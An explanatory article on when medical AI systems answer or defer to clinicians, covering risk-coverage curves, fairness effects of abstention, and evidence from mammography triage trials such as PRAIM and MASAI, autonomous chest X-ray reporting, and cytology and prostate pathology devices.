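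The best result on the real readings was 97.5% accuracy, from a small neural network whose only input was the name of the finding. Adding image features lowered its accuracy to 94.4%. A rule based only on the name must treat every X-ray the same way for a given finding. For example, it may always leave fractures to the AI and always show advice for an enlarged heart. This is useful and easy for a hospital to check, but it does not identify the individual patients who need a radiologist.

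A gain this large needs confirmation on more than 324 images. Pooling several radiologists tends to cancel out individual mistakes, so a hospital that defers to one radiologist may do worse. The study also reports only overall accuracy, which can be high even when many abnormalities are missed, because most findings are absent from most X-rays.

Sun and colleagues describe their study as the first to test learning to defer on medical images with real human readings. CoDoC had already used clinicians' recorded opinions, so the claim holds only if "learning to defer" excludes rules based on the AI's score alone, such as CoDoC's.

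### Reading a risk-coverage curve

Changing the threshold changes how many cases the AI answers and how many of those answers are wrong. A risk-coverage curve shows this tradeoff. To draw one, researchers rank the cases by the AI's confidence, from highest to lowest, move the threshold down the list, and plot the error rate among answered cases ("risk") against the share of cases answered ("coverage").

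Suppose two systems each assess the same 1,000 patients and would make 100 errors if they answered every case:

| Answer rate | Errors, system A | Error rate, A | Errors, system B | Error rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1.0% | 6 | 3.0% |
| 40% | 6 | 1.5% | 12 | 3.0% |
| 60% | 30 | 5.0% | 20 | 3.3% |
| 80% | 60 | 7.5% | 40 | 5.0% |
| 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 100 | 10.0% |

Papers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is roughly the average error rate across all answer rates. System B looks slightly better on this measure, averaging 4.9% over the five rows against 5.0% for system A. But the area gives equal weight to all answer rates, including those a clinic would never use. A clinic that tolerates at most 2% errors could let system A answer 400 patients, while system B could not meet that limit at any threshold in the table. If the clinic tolerated 5%, system B would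 be the better choice because it could answer 800 patients instead of 600.

A more informative measure is how many cases a system can answer within a stated error limit. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) reports this for eight vision-language models that looked for tumours or other gross abnormalities on brain scans. On 1,206 images from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no confidence threshold kept any model's error rate at or below 5%. With a limit of 10%, one model could answer 24.4% of the images, and none of the others could answer more than 2.5%. The researchers chose each threshold after seeing the correct answers, so performance on new images would probably be worse.

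The curve also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors. In a screening programme where 1% of women have cancer, a system that calls everyone healthy therefore has an error rate of only 1% at full coverage. The curve also leaves out what happens to the referred cases, so to assess a deferral rule, researchers need to plot the combined accuracy of the AI and clinician against the share of cases deferred, as Madras and colleagues did. In their test with an unreliable decision-maker, deferring roughly the first 40% of cases improved the combined accuracy.

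### New patients, scanners and clinicians

A deferral rule can fail when the conditions it was trained under change. A different prevalence changes a patient's probability of disease at a given score, as with the thresholds discussed earlier. It also affects Mozannar and Sontag's loss, which counts all errors equally. CoDoC should be less affected, because it balances sensitivity against specificity, and neither depends directly on prevalence. If the distributions of scores among healthy and diseased patients stay the same, its best deferral band should too, although the number of patients in it will change.

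A new scanner is harder to deal with because it can shift the AI's scores, moving some patients who should go to a clinician outside the deferral band. Dvijotham and colleagues had trained their mammography AI on images from the UK and the United States, but its accuracy dropped when they applied it to a US population that was not in the training data. CoDoC still improved on the local radiologists' sensitivity by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.2), but only after they had retuned the deferral rule on 8,783 local examinations, including 139 with cancer. They also report a benefit from as few as 40 cases, though these presumably included many more cancers than 40 consecutive screening examinations would. The UK study followed women for 39 months, so a clinic that replaces its scanner could wait years for equally complete outcome data.

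Testing on the wrong population can make a poor rule look safe. On healthy volunteers, one model in Sabbaghziarani and colleagues' study deferred no images and had an error rate of only about 4%. It labelled most images as having no tumour, which was always correct in that group. Among the glioma patients, it detected only 42% of the images with marked abnormalities.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) sets out the condition under which raising a confidence threshold reliably improves accuracy: no band of lower-confidence cases may be more accurate than the cases above it. In a test on film ratings where viewers' tastes had changed over time, a confidence score based on the amount of past data broke this condition as often as random abstention did. Film ratings differ from medical images, but a hospital can check the same condition on recent cases before relying on a threshold.

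The clinicians can change too. Patient B in the first example should go to a clinician who is right 97% of the time, but the AI should keep the case if the doctor on duty is right only 85% of the time. In the UK mammography data, CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader whose opinions it had not been trained on. All of these readers worked in the same national screening programme, so the result may not hold for a trainee on a night shift. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes newer methods that choose among several experts or defer to a varied population of them. These methods need data on how each clinician or type of clinician performs.

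### Unequal effects across patient groups

Having an AI answer only when it is confident can raise average accuracy while leaving some patients worse off. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied this in five datasets, including 156,848 chest X-rays used to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so an AI can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube or other support device, who may not yet have been diagnosed.

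Abstention does not reliably fix this, because the AI is confident in many of its wrong answers. Suppose such a group contains 100 patients. The AI is confident about 50 of them and diagnoses 20 of those correctly. It is uncertain about the other 50 and diagnoses 30 of those correctly. Its accuracy is 50% if it answers every case but 40% if it answers only the confident ones, even though abstaining may raise its accuracy for everyone else.

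On the X-rays, average accuracy improved as the AI answered fewer cases, but accuracy in the worst-performing group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. The clearest steady decline was in identifying hair colour from photographs of faces. In all five datasets, the worst-performing group did worse than it would have if the same numbers of correct and incorrect answers had been spread without regard to group. Jones and colleagues largely avoided the problem by first training models to be about equally accurate for every group. Abstention then helped every group, but this training requires developers to know which group each patient in the training data belongs to.

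Later studies found similar problems outside medicine. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can widen existing gaps. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), a model predicted incomes and abstained when uncertain. The share of high earners it misclassified as low earners still differed by 40 percentage points between white men and Black women. A rule that also rejected predictions at high risk of being unfair halved the largest gap between groups.

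Adding a fair clinician does not guarantee a fair system. Mozannar and Sontag tested a model that flagged offensive tweets, with a simulated expert who was equally accurate for tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The false-positive rates for the two kinds of tweet differed by 23 percentage points for the model alone and 3 points for the expert alone. When a confidence-based rule divided the tweets between the model and the expert, the gap grew to 45 points. The rule determines which of their errors remain in the final result, and those errors can fall unevenly across the two kinds of tweet.

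Deferral can also reduce a gap in accuracy. In the UK mammography data, the AI had a much lower specificity than the human reader for women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases, although it was not given their age, and recovered much of the lost accuracy, but it did not outperform the reader in this group. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) addresses such gaps more directly, with a separate predictor for each patient group and a trained rule that chooses among these predictors and a clinician. Developers need the group labels during training, but clinics can use the system without entering a patient's race, sex or age. Zhang and colleagues report better trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and clinicians' workload than methods that handle fairness and deferral separately.

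## Radiology: reporting the clearly normal and referring the rest

The mammography tests of CoDoC used past cases. In Germany, software that sorts mammograms in a similar way has been part of breast screening for years. In September 2026 its maker, the Berlin company Vara, announced European certification for a mode that reports some mammograms without a radiologist reading them.

Breast screening suits this arrangement because nearly everyone screened is healthy. In the German programme, two radiologists independently read four images of each woman. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests. According to Vara, around 97% of mammograms in such programmes are normal. Software that gives a final result only for mammograms it classes as normal, and refers the rest, could therefore take over much of the reading, provided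 it rarely classes a mammogram as normal when the woman has cancer.

### Two limits and a safety net

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes Vara's method, called decision referral. The AI gives each examination a score from 0 to 1. Below a lower limit, it labels the examination normal. Between the two limits, it makes no prediction and a radiologist reads the images as usual. Above the upper limit, a radiologist also reads the images first, but if she finds nothing suspicious, an alert prompts her to look again. The alert appears only after her first reading so that it doesn't influence her first impression.

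The researchers simulated this on past German examinations. Their main test set contained 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. They weighted the results to match the real mix of women in the programme. The first column below gives the target share of cancers to keep out of the "normal" group, which determined the lower limit. The second gives the target share of healthy women who should not trigger an alert, which determined the upper limit.

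| Cancers kept out of "normal" | Healthy women spared an alert | Share automated as normal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| 97% | 98% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 99% | 98% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| 97% | 99% | 63.0% | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| 97% | 95% | 63.0% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| One radiologist, no AI | – | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |

In the first three rows, only the lower limit changes. Suppose a million women attend and 6,000 have cancer. Relaxing the limit from 99% to 97% saves a radiologist about 185,000 readings, and the combined system misses about 72 more cancers, or one for every 2,600 readings saved. Relaxing it again to 95% saves another 108,000 readings and misses another 90 cancers, or one for every 1,200. The easiest examinations leave the radiologist's workload first, so each further cut results in more missed cancers per reading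 saved. A second reader working without the AI could still catch some of the missed cancers.

Moving the upper limit does not change the automated share. With the lower limit at 97%, making the alert more sensitive by setting it at 95% instead of 98% would find about 140 more cancers among the same million women. It would also wrongly flag about 22,000 more healthy women, whose images would then go to a consensus conference.

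All five configurations have a higher sensitivity than a single radiologist, even though each labels some cancers as normal, because the alerts recover more cancers than the normal label misses. But a screening programme could use the alerts and still have radiologists read every exam, so the benefit of the alerts does not justify leaving the normal group unread.

The simulation favoured the AI in two ways. It assumed that the radiologist accepted every alert, and it included only cancers that screening had found, so the AI was not penalised for missing cancers that both original readers had also missed. Leibig and colleagues also found that the AI did worse than the average radiologist when it had to assess every case. Its sensitivity was 84.6% and its specificity was 91.3%. Vara funded the study.

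### PRAIM: decision referral in German screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), known as PRAIM, reports how the method performed in practice. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 attended 12 German sites, and the analysis covers 461,818 of them. The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used it. This group had 260,739 women, and the control group had the other 201,079. According to MedTech Dive, Vara funded this study too, and the second author, Stefan Bunk, is a co-founder of the company.

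The AI labelled 56.7% of all examinations normal, but radiologists still read all of them. In the AI group, 3,959 examinations (1.5%) scored above the alert limit. The viewer displayed the alert for 2,233 of these, after a radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 (48%) of the displayed alerts, whereas the earlier simulation had assumed they would accept all of them. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but their counts do not show how often the second reader independently raised the same concern.

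The AI group had a 17.6% higher cancer detection rate (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and slightly fewer recalls. Both comparisons depend heavily on statistical adjustment.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw count | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw count | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The worklist showed the "normal" labels before anyone opened an examination, and Vara's viewer offered the normal examinations in a separate list. Some radiologists read those in the viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better zoom tools. This put more of the likely cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during data collection and replaced their original analysis plan. The new analysis gave most weight to examinations that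 were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who the two readers were and whether the AI had labelled the examination normal.

The raw difference is about 8%, so more than half of the 17.6% comes from that adjustment. The correction is sensible, and adding age, breast density and screening round to it left the result unchanged, but it can only balance what the researchers recorded. "Not normal" covers everything from a faint shadow to an obvious tumour. If a radiologist switched software after glimpsing something worrying, that would have biased the comparison, and adjusting for a two-way label can't fully correct it. Random assignment would have prevented this bias. A placebo analysis, in which the AI should have had no effect, found a difference of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

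Of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women, 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never have caused harm. The increase in invasive cancers, 0.4 per 1,000, was small enough to be due to chance.

### Cancers among the examinations labelled normal

Radiologists also read the examinations that the AI labelled normal, so PRAIM could directly count the cancers that automation would have missed. Across both study groups, the AI labelled 262,055 examinations normal. Radiologists found cancer in 45 of them, about 1 in 5,800, which made up 1.6% of all cancers found in the study. They also recalled 3,022 women from the AI-normal group who were not diagnosed with cancer, 67 for each of the 45 cancers.

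These figures explain what Eisemann and colleagues found when they simulated automation by recalculating the AI group's results as if nobody had read the normal examinations. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. Recalls were 15.0% lower instead of 2.5% lower, and the number of readings fell by 56.7%. Compared with AI-supported reading of every examination, automation would spare many healthy women a frightening recall but miss a small number of cancers.

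The count of 45 is a minimum because it leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. These are found only when a woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. The study required just 200 days of follow-up, and the researchers plan to examine these later cancers after two to three years.

The label may also have affected what radiologists found. They found cancer in 20 of 154,891 normal-labelled examinations in the AI group (1 in 7,700) and in 25 of 107,164 in the control group (1 in 4,300). The difference could be due to chance or to which radiologists used the viewer. Radiologists could also have looked less carefully when they saw the "normal" label, which would fit the median reading time of 16 seconds for these examinations, compared with 30 seconds for those with no confident prediction. If so, the control group's rate is the better estimate of what full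 human reading would find, and automation would miss about a third more cancers than the combined figure suggests.

### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, and at least one radiologist read every examination. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The analysis covers 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group, who joined between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

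An interim analysis covered the first 80,033 women. Detection rates were 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the rates in the later analysis were 6.4 and 5.0, and that the AI group required 44% less reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results, on interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay (2026), or about 82 cancers against 93. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, but it was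 too small to show that the AI group's lower rate was more than chance. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Epocrates reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI is better evidence than PRAIM that AI can safely reduce radiologists' reading, because its two groups were comparable from the start and its follow-up was long enough to count interval cancers. But it only supports replacing two readers with one for lower-risk examinations. A radiologist could still find a tumour in an examination with a score of 2, so the trial does not measure what would happen if no radiologist read it.

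A score limit also has to be rechecked whenever the software changes. MASAI used version 1.7 of the Transpara software. When researchers compared versions of an AI model on Norwegian screening data, the older one, also numbered 1.7, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule more than half of the women with those cancers would have had a single reading.

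### Vara's certificate for unread mammograms

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced a CE certification for "autonomous triage". Examinations that the system classifies as clearly normal can be reported as normal without a radiologist reading them, and at least one radiologist reads every other examination. The certificate covers organised population screening. It does not extend to women with symptoms or to diagnostic work, as Ana Maria Constantin (2026) explains in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*.

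The software's risk class did not need to change. An earlier entry in Grand Challenge's product catalogue already lists Vara in Class IIb, which covers medium-to-high-risk devices, but with an intended use that "aids in assessing" breast images. According to Vara's announcement, the company had also obtained a certificate for the AI to act as an independent second reader. The new requirement is for "at least one" radiologist, whereas in PRAIM's automation scenario two radiologists read every examination that the AI had not labelled normal. PRAIM did not test a programme that left the normal group unread and gave the rest only one human reader, which would cut human readings by nearly 80%.

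Vara attributes the certification mainly to ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), a system that sets the AI's limits for each screening site and then tracks mammography hardware, system health, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside defined bounds, radiologists at that site go back to reading everything. Vara presents this as the continuous human oversight that the EU AI Act will require of high-risk systems.

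Experience elsewhere supports such monitoring. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers running Google's mammography AI in the background at 12 sites in England's health service had to reset its thresholds because the images differed from the earlier test data. Monitoring would reveal a change like that quickly. If a new machine shifted the scores, for example, the share of examinations labelled normal might jump within days.

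A slow rise in missed cancers would be much harder to detect. A typical PRAIM site screened about 40,000 women in 20 months. At the rates in that study, the AI would label about 22,700 of them normal, and about four of those would have a cancer that radiologists could have found. A doubling to eight could plausibly be due to chance. In autonomous use no radiologist reads these images, so the site would learn of the cancers only through symptoms or at the next screening round. Having radiologists check a random 5% of the normal group would reveal a missed cancer about once every eight years at a site of that size. A reliable check would have to pool data from many sites and link it to cancer registries.

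Vara cites PRAIM as important evidence for the certificate. Constantin objects that the study tested a different mode from the certified one. This is the most serious criticism, because PRAIM's only result for unread mammograms comes from a scenario that Eisemann and colleagues call fictitious. Neither Vara's press release nor the longer post by its chief executive gives the limit for "clearly normal", the share of examinations below it or the expected number of missed cancers. Pixel Magazine asks what data support that limit (*IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista*, 2026). For devices in this class, the EU does not publish decision summaries like those the FDA issues for De Novo devices, so outsiders cannot check what evidence the notified body saw.

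Constantin also found that Vara gave inconsistent figures for its share of Germany's screening programme: more than 50% in the press release and more than 60% in the post from the same day. This is careless, but it has no bearing on whether the software misses cancers.

A CE mark permits a company to sell the device for this purpose, but does not settle who is liable when it is wrong. Pixel Magazine raises the question of who bears the legal risk if the AI misses a cancer. Two experts consulted by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence had foreseen this problem, according to the institute's *Expert comments* on AI in mammography. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* reports that British radiologists are uneasy about liability for AI more generally.

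The certificate has not yet changed screening for most women. Vara says it does not expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous triage immediately, and that any introduction will follow national guidelines. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) suggests the certificate may matter more as a precedent than for the number of mammograms the AI clears today.

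### Normal chest X-rays

Vara's claim to be first applies to breast imaging. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a CE mark in 2022 for reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports only the films it rates as normal with high confidence and refers all others. A CE mark does not guarantee that a country will allow reporting without a radiologist. According to a 2022 report from The Verge, copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev, the British company behold.ai had clearance to diagnose normal chest X-rays, but UK regulators still required a radiologist to evaluate every decision.

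*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested ChestLink on past chest X-rays from 1,529 adults at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists provided the reference standard. They classed an X-ray as abnormal if it showed any abnormality, however unimportant, and marked which findings were critical.

| ChestLink's output | Normal | Abnormal, not critical | Critical | Total |
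|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as normal | 120 | 9 | 1 | 130 |
| Referred | 309 | 474 | 616 | 1,399 |
| Total | 429 | 483 | 617 | 1,529 |

Plesner and colleagues emphasise that the AI caught 99.1% of abnormal films and 99.8% of critical ones. A hospital deciding whether to leave films unread would also want to know how often the automated reports were wrong. Of the 130 films reported automatically, ten (7.7%) had an abnormality and one had a critical finding. With so few films, the true rate of critical errors among automated reports could be as high as about 4%.

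The original radiologists' reports mentioned an abnormality on only 72.3% of the abnormal films and 93.5% of the critical ones. That comparison favours the AI too much for minor findings, because a radiologist may leave out a harmless or long-known change on purpose. For critical findings, it shows that radiologists also miss disease.

ChestLink automated less than a tenth of the films, compared with more than half of the mammograms in PRAIM. Much of the difference comes from the patients. In the Danish hospitals 72% of films were abnormal, so even perfect software could have automated only 28%. In a clinic that screens job applicants, 80% of films might be normal. If ChestLink handled normal and abnormal films there as it did in Denmark, it would automate about 23% of all films, and fewer than 1% of its reports would be wrong.

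A looser definition of normal also raises the share of films that AI can report. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner and colleagues tested whether a different product could recognise "unremarkable" films, which may show changes of no clinical importance. Of the 1,961 patients' films, 37% were unremarkable. With the threshold set to catch 99.9% of the remarkable films, the AI could correctly report about 9% of all films automatically. At 99%, it could correctly report about 18% but would miss about 12 remarkable films. Of two products that report "normal" films, one can therefore clear a film showing an old healed rib fracture while the other refers it.

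### When urgent-scan software stays silent

US hospitals use triage software to find emergencies, such as bleeding in the brain or a blocked artery. The software leaves every scan in the reading queue. It does not report scans as normal, so it issues no alert for most of them.

The software may raise no alert because it analysed the scan and found nothing, because it rejected the scan after the patient moved or the technician used the wrong settings, or because the scan never reached the server. A radiologist cannot tell these cases apart unless the worklist shows a separate status for scans that the software has not processed.

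The invented counts below show why the difference matters. A hospital performs 1,000 head scans, 100 of which show bleeding, and the software fails to process 50.

| Software status | Bleeding | No bleeding | Total | Share with bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 83 | 43 | 126 | 66% |
| Processed, no alert | 9 | 815 | 824 | 1.1% |
| Not processed | 8 | 42 | 50 | 16% |

If the worklist shows only whether there was an alert, the last two rows merge into a group of 874 in which 1.9% have bleeding, and the radiologist has no reason to pick out the 50 scans that need attention soonest. Patients who are confused or in pain may struggle to lie still, so unprocessed scans could well include more emergencies than the rest, as in this example.

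The failure warnings on the software's label help a hospital decide which scanners and settings to use, but the radiologist on duty can't use them to identify which scans failed that night. A "not processed" message on each failed scan would identify them with almost no extra effort.

The FDA has authorised autonomous software for eye photographs, but there is no clear public sign that it has done so for radiology. After Vara's announcement, the Brazilian vendor RT Medical wrote that no regulator, including the FDA, had previously authorised anything similar for breast imaging. According to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, two US radiology societies had asked the agency to wait until existing AI was in wider use and its safety had been documented under a radiologist's supervision.

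### The cases left for radiologists

These studies focus mostly on the examinations that radiologists might stop reading, but the ones they would still read differ from the full set. In PRAIM's AI group, the AI did not label 105,848 examinations normal. Subtracting the published counts gives 1,659 cancers among them, or 15.7 per 1,000, about two and a half times the rate in the AI group as a whole. Radiologists recalled 9.2% of these women, compared with 1.2% of those whose examinations the AI had labelled normal.

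This group includes both the examinations that scored high enough for an alert and those between the two limits. Eisemann and colleagues report how many cancers were found through accepted alerts, but their breakdown of AI predictions does not give the total number of cancers among all examinations that triggered an alert. Readers therefore cannot calculate from those counts how well radiologists did on the uncertain middle group, where a referral system depends on them most. Leibig and colleagues say only that cancer was about as common among referred examinations in their simulation as in the whole screening population.

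It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists saw and rejected were correct. Some were probably false alarms, and others may have been early cancers. Eisemann and colleagues expect the follow-up to show how many of each there were. Until then, nobody can say whether the 48% acceptance rate reflects good judgement or missed cancers.

PRAIM also sorts every examination into "normal" or "not normal", with no separate count for images that the software could not analyse properly. If a blurred image was classed as "not normal", the woman still got a full reading and came to no harm. But a site could not tell from these figures whether its referrals came from poor positioning, which it could correct, or from breasts that are hard to assess.

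The Danish chest X-ray studies contain even less about referral, because they used films that radiologists had already routinely reported. They show how many films would have been left for radiologists to read, but not whether patients with those 1,399 films would have received their reports sooner, or whether radiologists would read as accurately once the easy films were removed.

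## Pathology: slides set aside, slides sent for review

In pathology, the diagnosis of disease from cells and tissue, software was clearing normal cases long before Vara or ChestLink. In May 1998 the FDA approved AutoPap, a machine that examines Pap smears (cells from the cervix spread on a glass slide) and marks some as needing no human reading. The medical technology company BD now sells it as the FocalPoint Slide Profiler.

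### Cervical slides that nobody reads

An FDA advisory panel rejected the first application in September 1996. According to Citeline's *In Brief*, the manufacturer then added data from about 31,500 slides. The panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, as The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening* reported.

The approval entry, copied in *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, allows the machine to mark up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review. The machine must also select at least 15% for a second manual review, and laboratories may not use it on slides they have designated "high risk". The entry sets no maximum for how many of the slides marked as needing no further review may contain disease.

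According to BD's user manual (2022), the machine photographs each slide through a microscope, scores it for the likelihood of abnormal cells and ranks it within a batch. A slide with too few cells or faulty staining may fail processing. Staff can sometimes correct the fault and run the slide again, but otherwise a person screens the whole slide. A slide also has to pass a set of suitability tests before it can go unread, so the machine should not release a slide as normal if it could not analyse it. After people have called slides negative, the system selects those with the highest scores for a second review. Vara's mammography software has a similar two-limit design.

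Suppose a laboratory loads 1,000 slides and the machine fails to process 60. It can release at most 235 of the other 940, which leaves at least 765 for people to read. At least 141 slides then need a second reading, which brings the total to at least 906 readings. The reduction in readings is therefore much smaller than 25%, unless the laboratory was already rereading many negative slides.

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested how reliable the "no further review" label was, in a trial with samples from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester. In one arm, 48,271 slides had both a manual and an automation-assisted reading. FocalPoint, one of two automated systems in the trial, labelled 22% of its slides "no further review". These slides accounted for 3.1% of the detected cases of CIN2+ (moderate or more severe precancerous changes, or cancer). A slide with this label was therefore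 about one-seventh as likely as the average slide to come from a woman with detected CIN2+. As in PRAIM, these figures leave out disease that the human readers also missed.

The trial included a small number of abnormal samples from hospital clinics. Kitchener and colleagues report that the machine would have missed less than 1% of CIN2+ cases if the label had been restricted to routine screening samples. This supports the FDA's rule against using the machine on high-risk slides.

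Automation did worse when screeners used it to help them read slides. They looked at the areas the software had selected instead of searching the whole slide. They could read 60–80% more slides a day, but their sensitivity for CIN2+ was 8% lower than with manual reading. In most of the missed cases, the software had shown them the abnormal cells and they had not recognised them. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing assisted reading but thought the "no further review" label deserved further consideration.

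BD's guided system shows the screener up to ten areas of each slide, and its intended use does not include leaving slides unread. BD's product page still advertises the option of not reviewing up to 25% of the lowest-risk slides. Hologic's newer Genius system selects suspicious cells and displays them in a gallery for a reviewer, who goes back to the glass slide if uncertain, according to Innolitics' *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI algorithm*.

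*The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* reports that, in a study of 0.7 million women, cytologists agreed with more than 99% of an AI's "normal" classifications. This high figure partly reflects the fact that most screening slides are normal. In MAVARIC's paired arm, about 95% were negative, so "normal" labels assigned at random would have been right about 95% of the time. The share of all disease that falls in the "normal" group is a better measure. The UK National Screening Committee is still reviewing the evidence on digital cytology, according to IBMS, a British professional body for laboratory scientists.

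### A prostate device with only two answers

The FDA authorised Paige Prostate through the De Novo route in September 2021. It helps pathologists find cancer in needle biopsies, which are thin cores of prostate tissue. The decision summary, transcribed in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, describes only two results for a scanned slide: suspicious for cancer or not suspicious. On a suspicious slide, the software also marks the spot most likely to be cancer. The pathologist reads the whole slide and reaches a diagnosis before turning on the software's output. If she found no cancer but the software flags the slide, she looks again.

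In the main study, 16 pathologists read 527 slides, first without the software and then with it. Unlike the software, they had a third option, which was to defer and say they wanted extra stains, deeper cuts through the tissue or a colleague's opinion. The table shows the average results.

| Pathologist's reading | Cancer slides, without software | Cancer slides, with software | Benign slides, without software | Benign slides, with software |
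|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 75.6% | 80.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Deferred | 13.9% | 16.7% | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| No cancer | 10.5% | 3.2% | 88.4% | 89.5% |

The company counted deferrals as positive, and by that measure sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%. Counting only firm diagnoses of cancer, it rose from 75.6% to 80.2%. Counting deferrals makes sense if the pathologist will order more tests, but it means the headline gain of 7.3 percentage points includes cancers that were flagged for further investigation and not yet diagnosed. After seeing the software's output, each pathologist moved an average of 13.3 of the 171 cancer slides out of "no cancer", and deferred 10.6 of these for further investigation.

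The FDA expected a substantially smaller benefit per patient than per slide. Doctors often take 12 to 14 biopsy cores from each man, and many men with cancer have it in several cores, so a pathologist who misses it on one slide may find it on another. The study also did not allow the extra stains that pathologists normally use when in doubt.

The software has only two outputs, so it cannot distinguish suspected cancer from a poor image. In a separate test of the software alone, it wrongly flagged 25 of 417 benign slides. According to the summary, blur, pen marks and other artefacts caused these errors. If the software could return "ungradable", the laboratory would have known to clean or rescan these slides. When it returns "suspicious" instead, the pathologist looks for cancer in a blurred patch.

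The software's two-category output also hides borderline slides. Technicians scanned 36 benign slides on three different scanners, and the software gave the correct answer all three times for 30 of them. It gave seven wrong answers across the other six, labelling each slide "suspicious" on at least one scanner and "not suspicious" on another. A middle category could have caught some of these slides, but the pathologist sees only a firm answer that depends on which scanner the laboratory used.

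Pathologists use the category "atypical small acinar proliferation" for glands that look suspicious but not abnormal enough for a diagnosis of cancer. The company counted these slides as cancer, and they made up 11 of the 311 cancer slides in the test of the software alone. This is reasonable for software meant to prompt a second look, but it means that the software's "suspicious" result covers both clear cancers and tissue that an expert would leave undecided. Losing that distinction matters less because a pathologist reads every slide anyway.

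Galen Second Read, cleared after Paige Prostate, re-examines prostate biopsies that a pathologist has already called benign and flags some for another look. Innolitics' *Galen Second Read* gives a specificity of 91.6% per slide but only 46.9% per case, so the software would flag more than half of truly benign cases. Specificity is lower per case because each case contains several slides, and a false alarm on any one of them sends the case back. If false alarms were independent, a benign case with nine slides would have a 45% chance of having none. A laboratory that planned its staffing from the per-slide figure would badly underestimate how many cases pathologists have to reopen. Sensitivity was about 81% both per slide and per case.

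### Setting limits from held-out cases

Conformal prediction can add a middle category to an AI that lacks one. Developers choose an acceptable error rate, then determine when the AI can rule out a diagnosis by testing it on cases with known diagnoses that were held out from training. For each new case, the AI returns the set of diagnoses it has not ruled out.

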